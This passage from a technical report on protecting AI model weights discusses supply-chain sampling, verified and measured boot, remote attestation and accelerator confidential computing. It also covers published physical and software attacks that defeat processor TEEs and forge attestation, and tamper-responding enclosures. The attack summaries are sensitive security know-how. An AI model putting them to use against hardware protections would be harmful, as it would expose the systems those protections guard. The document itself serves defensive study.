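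The last entry in the table is a realistic concern. Infosecurity Magazine's *Potential Backdoor in Gigabyte PCs Exposes Supply Chain Risks* describes a flaw that Eclypsium found in the firmware of hundreds of PC models. The manufacturer's code installed a program at start-up that downloaded more software insecurely. A computer can reject every unsigned update and still have a flaw like this, so the buyer also needs to examine what the approved firmware does.

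All three tests examine the accelerator and reveal little about the rest of the server, so an implant on the motherboard could leave every result unchanged.

### How many devices to inspect

Cryptographic checks are quick enough to run on every machine once the buyer has automated them. The NSA guide accepts random sampling only as a temporary measure until that automation is in place. X-rays and detailed electrical tests take much longer, so a buyer with thousands of accelerators may have to test only a sample.

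Suppose that a delivery contains 1,000 devices, of which 10 are altered, and that an inspection always recognises an altered device. If staff choose 260 at random, they miss the tampering only when all 10 altered devices are among the 740 they leave out. The chance of that is

740/1,000 × 739/999 × … × 731/991 ≈ 0.05

so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one device is altered, the chance of finding it is simply the share of devices inspected. Reaching 95% then takes 950 inspections.

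Real inspections are less reliable. If an inspector recognises an altered device only half the time, each altered device has a 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.13 chance of being chosen and recognised. With 10 altered devices, the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.87¹⁰, or 25%.

| Altered devices among 1,000 | Chance of recognising an altered device on inspection | Chance of finding at least one in 260 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
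|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | Almost 100% | About 30 |
| 10 | 100% | 95% | About 260 |
| 10 | 50% | 75% | About 520 |
| 10 | 10% | 23% | Out of reach; inspecting all 1,000 gives 65% |
| 1 | 100% | 26% | 950 |
| 1 | 50% | 13% | Out of reach; inspecting all 1,000 gives 50% |

Sampling works well against bulk tampering, such as a reseller mixing counterfeits into a large order, but it is likely to miss a single server that a spy has altered for one customer.

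The table is also too optimistic because it assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to notice the problem. If 10 devices carry the same implant and the inspector's method cannot detect it, examining all 10 is no better than examining one. A buyer worried about a skilled attacker may gain more by using two different methods on fewer devices than by using one method on many.

The buyer should inspect every device bound for the most sensitive work and a sample of the rest. For a laboratory, this could mean X-raying each server that will enter a Weight Enclave. The buyer should draw the sample itself after delivery, since a supplier who knows which devices the buyer will inspect can make sure those are clean. The buyer can also assign servers to sensitive and ordinary work at random after they arrive, so that an attacker who alters one server cannot know where it will end up. If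 staff find even one altered device, they should stop sampling and inspect the whole delivery.

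## Checking firmware at start-up and proving what is running

A server that passed every inspection on delivery could still load altered firmware the next time it starts. Firmware needs particular care because it sets up the machine's other protections. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who can modify an accelerator's firmware can turn off its memory isolation, attestation and encryption. Verified boot stops code without a valid signature from running, while measured boot records what ran so that someone else can check it.

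### Verified boot

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how a server with Nvidia accelerators starts:

1. The components test themselves, beginning with their roots of trust.
2. The motherboard's firmware fetches the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system, and checks its signature against certificates stored on the board. If the signature is missing or invalid, or its certificate has been revoked, the machine halts.
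3. The bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has to pass the same kind of check.
4. The kernel checks the signatures on drivers, including the accelerator's.

The accelerator also checks its own firmware. Its root of trust holds a factory-installed key and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The hardware then blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

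The check is only as strict as the list of accepted signers. Many motherboards come with certificates from the main operating-system vendors, so they will run a wide range of software that the owner never intended to use. An organisation that runs one version of one operating system can replace these certificates with its own.

Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker may try to reinstall it. Manufacturers can block such downgrades. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, once a server has version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for Hopper, the accelerator generation before Blackwell, it cannot return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This also prevents the operator from undoing a faulty update, so it makes sense to test each one on a few machines first.

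### Measured boot

In measured boot, each piece of code hashes the next piece before running it and sends the hash to a register in the root of trust. Software cannot write a value of its choice to this register. It can only trigger an update, which follows a fixed rule:

new register = hash(old register, hash of component)

The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts. Because each new value depends on the old one, the final value reflects every component and the order in which they ran.

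A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. Suppose the hash in the rule multiplies the old register value by 37, adds the component's hash and keeps the last two digits. The machine loads firmware, a bootloader and a driver, whose hashes are 12, 47 and 83. An attacker then alters one byte of the bootloader, which changes its hash from 47 to 05.

| Component | Genuine machine | Register | Machine with altered bootloader | Register |
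|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 00 | | 00 |
| Firmware | 37 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 37 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Bootloader | 37 × 12 + 47 = 491 | 91 | 37 × 12 + 5 = 449 | 49 |
| Driver | 37 × 91 + 83 = 3,450 | 50 | 37 × 49 + 83 = 1,896 | 96 |

The driver is the same in both cases, but the final value is 96 instead of 50. Loading the genuine bootloader and driver in the opposite order would give 46.

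An attacker could cheat the toy rule by loading a driver whose hash is 37 after the altered bootloader, which would bring the register back to 50. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding a component that restores the expected value is not feasible.

The altered bootloader cannot hide its own hash, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran. The bootloader could load a malicious driver and record the genuine driver's hash, but the register would still end at 96. An inspector uses the machine's log of hashes to find out which component changed. The inspector checks the log by repeating the calculation from it and confirming that the result matches the register.

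Measured boot does not by itself stop a machine with the wrong final value from running normally. Somebody has to act on the value, or the owner can have the TPM release a disk-encryption key only when the register is correct. The register also covers only what the machine measured at start-up, so it would not have reflected the change Eclypsium's researchers made to a model's weights in the memory of a running server.

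### An attestation exchange, step by step

Suppose a laboratory wants to run secret weights on a rented server with an Intel processor and Blackwell accelerators. It has already sent the encrypted weights and now has to decide whether to release the key. The software that will use the weights runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the processor's TEE. Even the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, should not be able to read this machine's contents.

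1. The laboratory's key server sends a fresh random number to the virtual machine.
2. The processor signs a report containing the hash of the software that the virtual machine started with. Each accelerator signs a report on its firmware and settings. Both kinds of report include the random number.
3. The key server checks the signatures and follows the certificate chain. One certificate vouches for the device's key, another vouches for the signer of that certificate, and so on up to a root certificate from Intel or Nvidia. The key server also checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them.
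4. It compares the measurements with reference values. Nvidia publishes these for its firmware in signed files called reference integrity manifests. The laboratory has to supply the values for its own software.
5. It checks versions and settings. Nvidia's H100 accelerator, for example, has a developer mode for its confidential computing features, and ACM Queue, a computing magazine, notes that the attestation report shows when that mode is on. A key server should refuse such a machine.
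6. If everything passes, the key server encrypts the weights key so that only this virtual machine can read it. Otherwise it withholds the key and alerts staff.

For step 6, the virtual machine can create a key pair inside the TEE and include the public key in its signed report. Tying the report securely to the connection that carries the secret is hard in practice. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures most web connections. An attacker could divert a client to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The affected products included a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

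*AMD SEV-SNP*, a 2026 primer on AMD's TEE, notes that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". If the laboratory's own software has a flaw that leaks weights, every step above will still succeed.

### Open standards

Attestation would be unmanageable if every component used its own message format. Three open standards deal with different parts of the problem.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages that server components use to exchange certificates and measurements and to set up an encrypted session. Nvidia's accelerators use it to communicate with the confidential virtual machine.

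DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, gives a device an identity that depends on its firmware. The chip starts with a unique secret and combines it with the hash of the first piece of firmware to produce a new secret. That firmware combines the new secret with the hash of the next piece, and so on. Each stage erases its own secret before handing over control. Altered firmware therefore produces different secrets and cannot sign as the genuine version. DICE needs very little circuitry, so it suits components too small or cheap to have a TPM.

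Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project. It uses DICE for device identity. Anyone can examine the design for mistakes, which is rarely possible with a manufacturer's private one. A customer still has to trust that the factory built the published circuit and added nothing to it.

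A buyer should ask which versions of these standards a product implements and what its measurements cover. A server can support SPDM on its accelerators but have a management processor that provides no measurements.

### What accelerators support in 2026

#### Nvidia

Nvidia's Hopper generation introduced confidential computing on accelerators. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor but does not encrypt its own memory or the NVLink connections between accelerators. Using several H100s securely therefore requires sending data through the main processor, which is slower. Nvidia also offers a mode for groups of Hopper accelerators that it says leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. Attestation in that mode covers the switches as well as the accelerators. A customer who sees only that "confidential computing"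 is on would not know which connections it protects.

Blackwell adds NVLink encryption. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell also encrypts accelerator memory, but Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 standard treats data in accelerator memory as unencrypted during computation. A buyer worried about physical attacks should get a written answer from Nvidia on whether this memory is encrypted.

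Confidential computing now slows most uses only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 accelerators. Well-configured inference (running a trained model) lost about 1–3% of its speed. Training on all eight accelerators lost 10–13% because they constantly exchange encrypted data, which would add roughly 10 days to a 90-day training run. Standard inference software with poor settings lost 30–40%, so an organisation that finds the feature too slow may only need to change its configuration. The researchers, from the company Confidential.ai, did not test whether the protection works.

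Vera Rubin, the next generation, extends protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 main processors, and calls it the first platform to do so at this scale. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform was in production by June 2026 and lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Encrypting these connections is important for large models, which run on many accelerators at once, because it prevents anyone from reading the weights by tapping a cable inside the rack.

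Rubin's network cards have their own secure boot and attestation. Nvidia also describes a separate processor, BlueField-4, as a single trusted control point for setting up and isolating workloads. Moving control off the main processor protects that control from a hacked operating system, but a flaw in BlueField-4's firmware could affect everything it controls. The firmware's measurements therefore belong in the attestation policy alongside those of the accelerators.

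Independent scrutiny of Nvidia's system is at an early stage. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) aimed to establish how the system works, as a foundation for later security research.

#### AMD and Google

AMD's best-established trusted execution environment, SEV-SNP, is built into its CPUs and can serve as the host environment for Nvidia's accelerators. AMD's Helios rack competes with Nvidia's Vera Rubin. VentureBeat contrasts the two companies' approaches: Nvidia builds confidential computing into every component, while AMD emphasizes open standards for connecting accelerators. An open standard does not guarantee encryption, so a Helios customer should ask whether each link is encrypted.

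Google uses Titan, a security chip it designed, as its root of trust. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) illustrates this approach with the Titan-backed TPU v5p, which dates from 2023 and is therefore weak evidence about newer TPUs. Most customers rent TPUs from Google and depend on it for the chip, firmware and data centre. Attestation mainly helps them detect mistakes and tampering by individual insiders, because Google controls both the device and the records used to verify it.

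### What SL5 requires, and where current chips fall short

The SL5 standard applies three of NIST's integrity controls to accelerators in Weight Enclaves:

- **SI-7(9), verifying the boot process.** The accelerator checks its start-up code from a hardware root of trust and stores the measurements for attestation.
- **SI-7(10), protecting boot firmware.** The accelerator accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker has full control of the host computer. Hardware also protects the place where the firmware is stored.
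- **SI-7(15), authenticating code.** Every program on the accelerator needs a valid signature, including the small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

The standard leaves the boot process of other components, such as management processors, to existing frameworks like CNSSI 1253 and the laboratory's own policies.

SI-7(15) is the hardest of the three to meet because signing individual programs is not enough. Thiergart and colleagues describe composition attacks, in which a compromised host runs approved operations in an order that leaks secrets. For example, a program that copies a block of memory and another that returns results to the host may both be necessary and individually harmless, but running one after the other on the wrong data could leak the weights.

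Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. The firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, a laboratory could combine many operations into one larger program and verify that it cannot leak data, either alone or together with other approved programs. This would not require a chip maker's help, but the laboratory's engineers would have to repeat the verification whenever the program changed. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning and research into how models work internally.

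They also report that Blackwell relies on a TEE in the main processor to verify code as well as to isolate memory. Under SL5, accelerators must also authenticate one another without relying on the host. Encrypting more connections, as Rubin does, would not by itself remove the dependence on the main processor. The laboratory would have to find out which chip controls who can read the accelerator's memory.

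### Physical attacks on TEEs

This dependence matters because researchers have repeatedly broken processor TEEs with cheap hardware attached to a server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed one attack in October 2025 and summarise it in *TEE.fail* (2026). De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed another in September 2026 in *DDRop* (2026). The table compares both with Battering RAM, an attack from autumn 2025 that preceded the *TEE.fail* attack. SGX and TDX are Intel's TEEs, and DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory.

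| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Systems affected | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Confidentiality and integrity of protected memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | Confidentiality of protected memory, which then exposed attestation keys | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | Freshness, the assurance that memory holds the latest data; on TDX, attestation as well | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts |

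The costs exclude the researchers' time, and the attacker also needs control of the server's software. But earlier work had put the cost of similar equipment at around $170,000, which made an attack seem much less likely. The DDRop team has published its designs, so a later attacker would not have to repeat the research.

The damage to attestation is more serious than the theft of data from one machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel systems, which let them sign false reports for software running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation without compromising an accelerator, by presenting a genuine report from one in a different computer. This worked because Nvidia's reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

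De Meulemeester and colleagues made a virtual machine they controlled pass as a trusted one on Intel TDX, even with the stronger of Intel's two memory-integrity settings. With the default setting, they could also read another customer's protected memory and then restore the original state, leaving its attestation status unchanged. The effects on AMD's trusted execution environment were more limited.

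All three attacks exploit trade-offs that let TEEs protect large amounts of memory. Intel's early version for personal computers had stronger encryption and protection against the replay of old data, but covered at most 512 MB. Server versions cover a terabyte or more but omit some of those protections. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that fixing the encryption weakness behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires changing the processor's hardware. Servers already in use will therefore remain vulnerable.

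#### The vendors' replies

AMD and Intel responded that their products do not promise protection against these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged. Intel told Goodin that complete protection would add significantly to the cost of ownership, while Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk to its accelerators. Intel and AMD gave the same reply to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

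The exclusion is a choice, not a technical limit. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. The attack was outside the threat model, but AMD released firmware fixes for it in December 2025.

The vendors' position is consistent with their technical documents, but customers could easily miss it. Goodin found that chip makers and their customers promote TEEs for servers in remote locations, where physical access is one of the main threats. The AMD primer describes a cloud customer who distrusts the provider's software but accepts having to trust the provider not to attack the hardware. That is reasonable if the customer fears a hacked hypervisor, but much less so if the customer fears the provider itself or a government that can compel the provider to cooperate.

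#### Attacks that need no physical access

Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack called Fabricked in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports using software alone, with a 100% success rate. Guarding the building would therefore not have stopped it. AMD treated this as a flaw and issued updates. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum version numbers that customers should require in attestation reports. Customers must add these numbers to step 5 of their own checks, or their key servers will keep accepting unpatched machines.

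*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which date from 2021. Someone with that secret could sign a report showing a fully updated processor, whatever was really running, so checking version numbers cannot solve the problem. A cautious laboratory would not release secret weights to that generation of processors.

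### Releasing keys only to known machines

An attestation report identifies a chip but not the building it is in. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell a reputable facility from "an attacker's basement".

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only processors known to be in secure locations. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it guards. A laboratory with its own data centre can do this fairly easily by recording the identity of every processor and accelerator on delivery, along with which ones share a server. Its key server then rejects any device or combination not on the list. This would stop an attacker who extracts a key from a processor bought elsewhere, or who uses a report from an accelerator in another building. A cloud customer has to get the list from the provider and trust that it is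 accurate.

The list does not help if the attacker can reach one of the machines on it. De Meulemeester and colleagues estimate that someone could install their device in minutes, and they name rogue technicians, tampering in transit and legal compulsion as possible routes. Protection against rogue technicians depends on locks, sensors and enclosures that keep them from working on a server alone and unnoticed.

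## Enclosures, sensors and automatic erasure

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds a device with sensors and erases its cryptographic keys when a sensor detects an intrusion. Banks have long relied on such enclosures to protect hardware security modules, small computers that store and use these keys. Independent laboratories have certified a few of these enclosures, but only for devices that are much smaller and produce much less heat than a rack of AI accelerators.

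### How the enclosure works

The main sensor is usually a conductive mesh, a thin sheet of fine zigzag tracks wrapped around the device. A monitoring circuit measures the mesh's electrical resistance or its capacitance (its ability to hold charge). Drilling or cutting through the sheet breaks tracks or pushes them together, which changes the reading.

The tracks should be hard to find, because an attacker who finds them may be able to work around them. According to *Tamper Resistance*, IBM's 4758, a leading security module of the early 2000s, had four overlapping patterns of tracks in a plastic sheet, set in a chemically similar plastic. An attacker cutting into it would struggle even to detect them. Earlier products used a weaker design, with loops of wire set in epoxy. In 2018, the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov showed that a skilled attacker could reach a live circuit protected this way.

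Other sensors detect attacks that might leave the mesh intact. A light sensor reacts when someone opens a dark enclosure, and a voltage sensor detects attempts to make the chip misbehave by disturbing its power supply. Temperature sensors detect attempts to freeze the memory, which could give an attacker time to read the keys. Memory normally loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but some types keep them for several seconds below about −20°C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

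A backup battery keeps the sensors and the key memory running when the device is unplugged. Without it, an attacker could switch the device off and then open it.

Erasure has to be fast, so designers limit how much data must be erased. The device encrypts most of its secrets with a master key, and the alarm circuit only has to overwrite that key. The circuit should work without any software, since the attacker may control the software. Overwriting may not fully erase a key that has stayed in memory for a long time. In one security module that had used the same master keys for years, about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values at power-up. A device therefore needs to change its keys, or the way it stores them, from time to time.

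### An established case: IBM's 4770

The 4770, a successor to the 4758, is a card that plugs into a server. IBM's security policy (2023) describes two kinds of alarm.

| | Soft event | Hard event |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Below 0°C or above 83°C | Below −38°C or above 90°C, or changing too fast |
| Voltage | 5 V supply below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | 5 V supply above 6.28 V, 3.3 V supply or battery above 4.2 V, or battery below 2.4 V |
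| Physical | None | Penetration of the mesh |
| Response | The card stops until conditions return to normal and keeps its keys | The card erases its keys in under a millisecond and never works again |

The two thresholds make it less likely that a faulty fan will destroy a card. A flat battery will destroy a card even if nobody has tampered with the card, so owners have to monitor the battery and replace it promptly.

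The evidence for this family of products is unusually good. The 4770 has the highest rating under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules that requires testing by a licensed laboratory. In a more open-ended test, Ross Anderson and his students tried to break the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. They did find flaws in the commands that its banking software accepted. A programmer could use these flaws to extract keys and PINs, and an enclosure cannot prevent this because the software itself releases the secrets.

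The 4770's rating is under FIPS 140-2, and Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* notes that all validations under that standard moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026. The change is administrative and does not mean that anyone has broken the card, but a new buyer should ask for a certificate under the current standard, FIPS 140-3.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the official text of FIPS 140-3, refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 for most of the detail. The table draws on summaries of the physical requirements from AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) and the testing laboratory atsec (2019). Each level adds to the requirements of the one before.

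| Level | Physical requirements | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | Nothing to stop or reveal an intruder |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the internal workings | Depends on someone inspecting it |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, resistance to probing through openings, and immediate erasure of unprotected secrets if someone opens a cover or door; protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage | Sensors need not cover the walls |
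| 4 | Detection and response across the whole enclosure; active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and against deliberately induced faults | Laboratory tests cannot anticipate every attack by a state |

These levels are unrelated to RAND's five security levels for AI developers, although AMD abbreviates them in the same way, as SL1 to SL4.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for a device that a skilled attacker can handle in private. Anderson describes a huge gap between these levels in the two earlier versions of the standard, and says experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. Buyers should also check the physical security rating separately, because a certificate rates several areas and its overall level is the lowest of those ratings.

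Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 standard sets a minimum of FIPS Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between facilities. Its guidance on SR-9 does not set a FIPS level for accelerators, so a laboratory has to write its own requirement.

### Why accelerators are harder to enclose

Heat is the most obvious difficulty. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the heat output of an Nvidia B200 at up to 1,200 W. In a rack of 72, the accelerators alone would give off about 86 kW. If the mesh goes between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If it goes around both, air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, or sealing a loop of liquid within the enclosure and transferring heat out through the enclosure wall.

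High-speed links are another problem. Supermicro's *Secure AI* describes accelerators connected at 1.8 terabytes per second. Every cable that leaves the enclosure needs an opening in the mesh, and its data needs encryption that runs at the link's full speed. A larger enclosure keeps more of the links inside but makes repairs harder.

The more accelerators an enclosure holds, the more often it will need repairs. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that an enclosure needs a repair that year is 5% with one accelerator, 34% with eight and 98% with 72. Regularly opening the enclosure for repairs weakens its protection, because it gives technicians access, and Anderson considers the maintenance engineer the difficult opponent for a security module. Operators could instead seal in spare accelerators and leave the broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne expect this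 to be simpler in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

Accelerators also hold far more secret data in use than security modules do. A security module can erase one short key, but the Blackwell Ultra accelerators that Supermicro describes have 288 GB of memory each. Even the older H100, with 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of about 3 terabytes per second, would need around 27 milliseconds to overwrite it all, many times longer than IBM's card takes to erase its keys. Cutting the power instead is too slow, because the contents can take seconds to fade. If the accelerator encrypts its memory, erasing the memory key is enough to protect the data stored there, but the compute cores still contain unencrypted data that must be cleared.

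### Where SL5 puts the boundary

To apply the rule from Thiergart and colleagues that tamper protection must cover every place where confidential data is unencrypted, a laboratory can trace the weights through a server and check each point in turn:

- **Compute cores.** The weights have to be unencrypted here during computation, so the enclosure must at least surround the chip.
- **Accelerator memory.** This sits in the same package as the chip, so including it adds little to the size. A laboratory without proof that the memory is encrypted should include it.
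- **Links between accelerators.** These can run outside the enclosure only if the accelerators encrypt them, as VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks do.
- **The server's main memory.** If decrypted weights pass through it, the whole server belongs inside. Encryption by the main processor's TEE is not enough, because cheap equipment has defeated it.

If a laboratory has encryption everywhere it is needed, it could use an enclosure the size of a chip package. Otherwise, it may have to enclose a whole rack or even a room. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to design and deploy because they need less integration with the accelerator. But an attacker who breaches one reaches many accelerators.

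The SL5 standard separately calls for shielded racks around Weight Enclave systems. Shielding blocks radio emissions that could reveal what a machine is computing, but it does not detect intruders or erase data, so a laboratory that buys these racks still has to add tamper sensors and automatic erasure.

### Designs for AI hardware

#### Envelopes without batteries

A battery adds weight, eventually runs down and complicates shipping. In 2018, a team at the German research organisation Fraunhofer presented an alternative called B-TREPID, a mesh of electrodes that wraps around a device and acts as a physically unclonable function. At power-up, a circuit checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits, measures the capacitances between its electrodes and uses them to derive the key that decrypts the device's data. When the team drilled into the mesh with a 0.3 mm drill, the capacitances changed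 and the data became unreadable.

The envelope needs no battery because no key exists while the device is off. But this does not protect a running accelerator, whose key and weights are already in use. Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks. A sensible design would use the envelope to check for tampering at power-up and ordinary sensors to detect it while the machine runs. *FORTRESS*, a later envelope with a built-in sensor, is also designed to overcome the limited battery life of earlier devices.

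#### Sensing a whole computer by radio

Radio waves inside a case bounce off everything in it, so adding or moving an object changes the signal. *Enclosure-PUF*, from the Chaos Communication Congress, describes a 2018 demonstration that used this effect to protect secrets in ordinary computers without a circuit to detect attacks or delete data. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) continues work on sensing across a whole enclosure.

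The method is attractive for AI servers because it can be fitted to existing machines and does not need a mesh around every surface. However, Petrie and Aarne report that detection tests of one prototype had used only metal probes. The fans or moving coolant in an AI server could disturb the signal, so a buyer should ask for tests in a working server under full load.

#### FlexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposal for accelerators that can prove or enforce compliance with rules about AI development, such as a limit on the size of a training run. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the accelerator, its memory and a separate secure processor in one enclosure. If someone tampered with it, the enclosure would wipe the secrets on both chips and permanently disable the accelerator, for example by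 blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

The main adversary may be the accelerator's owner, who could want to evade the rules. Defending against the owner is harder than protecting a laboratory's own weights, because the owner has unlimited time with the device. Tamper evidence could be enough if inspectors only need to verify past use, but guarantees about future use require an enclosure that disables the accelerator before the owner can remove the controls.

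The 2024 report announced a proof of concept costing less than $5,000 per unit, which was not meant to meet all the security requirements. The 2025 report still described building a tamper-evident enclosure as a future project. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they could not estimate the cost per device. O'Gara and colleagues also list tamper protection against well-resourced attackers as an open challenge.

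#### Commercial enclosures

Private Machines, a New York company, sells enclosures for whole servers. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes its ENFORCER R1 as a Level 4 enclosure that immediately erases its keys when someone tampers with it. Penumbra Security, an outside laboratory, tested it under FIPS 140-2. The version names match small general-purpose server boards, so the certificate gives little information about cooling or connecting a rack of accelerators. A newer model, the R2, was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025).

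HashiCorp's partner listing *Private Machines* claims that unauthorised parties cannot reach the data in another of the company's servers, even with physical access. A Level 4 certificate supports the narrower claim that a particular version passed a defined set of tests.

The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h states that the company's product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. A buyer should ask which laboratory has confirmed this and on which accelerator.

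#### Destroying the chip

BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) argues that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than zeroisation, and describes tests of small explosive charges on Nvidia P100 accelerators. Of eight tests with different arrangements, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker considered a properly positioned charge reliable, but eight varied tests are too few to establish that. The speaker left connecting the charge to a tamper sensor for future work.

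The table compares the evidence for these designs and for IBM's card.

| Design | Published result | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 4770 | Level 4 under FIPS 140-2 | Outside laboratory |
| ENFORCER R1 | Level 4 enclosure under FIPS 140-2 | Outside laboratory |
| B-TREPID envelope | Detected a 0.3 mm drill | Its developers |
| Radio sensing | Detected metal probes | Researchers working on the method |
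| FlexHEG enclosure | Proof of concept that does not meet all the requirements | No outside test reported |
| TamperSec enclosure | Company's description only | No outside test reported |
| Explosive charge | Destroyed the chip in four of eight tests | Its designer, with a licensed explosives specialist |

Neither of the two products with outside certification contains a modern AI accelerator. A laboratory can already use a certified module to protect the keys that unlock its weights, but it has to protect the accelerators with guarded rooms and alarmed racks.

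### What false alarms cost

More sensitive sensors miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Vibration and electrical interference can cause these, and Anderson considers temperature the worst cause. A bank with ten security modules may never see a false alarm, but an AI developer with thousands of enclosures has to plan for them.

Suppose that each enclosure has one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation. The expected number is

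false alarms = enclosures × years × alarms per enclosure-year

With 100,000 enclosures, that gives 100,000 × 1 × 0.001 = 100 unnecessary erasures a year. For a 90-day training run on 10,000 accelerators, each in its own enclosure, the result is 10,000 × 90/365 × 0.001 ≈ 2.5. The chance of completing the run without an unnecessary erasure is about 8%.

The effect of 2.5 erasures depends on what each one interrupts. In a run where all the accelerators work in step, losing one can stop the rest. If staff save a checkpoint every hour, each alarm destroys half an hour of work on average. If replacing the accelerator and restarting takes another half hour, the total loss is about 2.5 hours out of 2,160, or 0.1% of the run. That is a small loss in return for protecting secret weights. The loss could be far greater if an enclosure held the only copy of a key needed to read the checkpoints, so the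 laboratory should keep another copy in a separately protected module.

With larger enclosures of 72 accelerators each, the same run needs 139 enclosures and has about 0.03 false alarms, if the rate per enclosure stays the same. That rate may well rise with size, because a larger enclosure has more mesh and more sensors. Each alarm also removes 72 accelerators at once.

The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. A cooling failure could overheat every enclosure in a hall within minutes, and 10,000 simultaneous erasures would be much worse than 2.5 spread over three months. Soft and hard thresholds like IBM's reduce this risk. Before loading any important keys, a laboratory should test what the enclosures do when the cooling or power fails.

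Suppliers may find it hard to prove a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms, they would need about 3,000 enclosure-years of operation to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per 1,000 enclosure-years. Reducing the chance of any false alarm in the 90-day run to 10% would require a rate of about one per 23,000 enclosure-years, which few suppliers could demonstrate before a product is in wide use.

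*Towards autonomous physical security defenses using machine learning* argues that fixed responses to tampering can make systems less available, and proposes more intelligent defences that keep systems running longer. A trained model might learn to distinguish the vibration of a passing forklift from that of a drill, but it could also learn to ignore a real attack that resembles ordinary vibration. It would be safer to use the model for ambiguous readings and still have a broken mesh trigger erasure directly.

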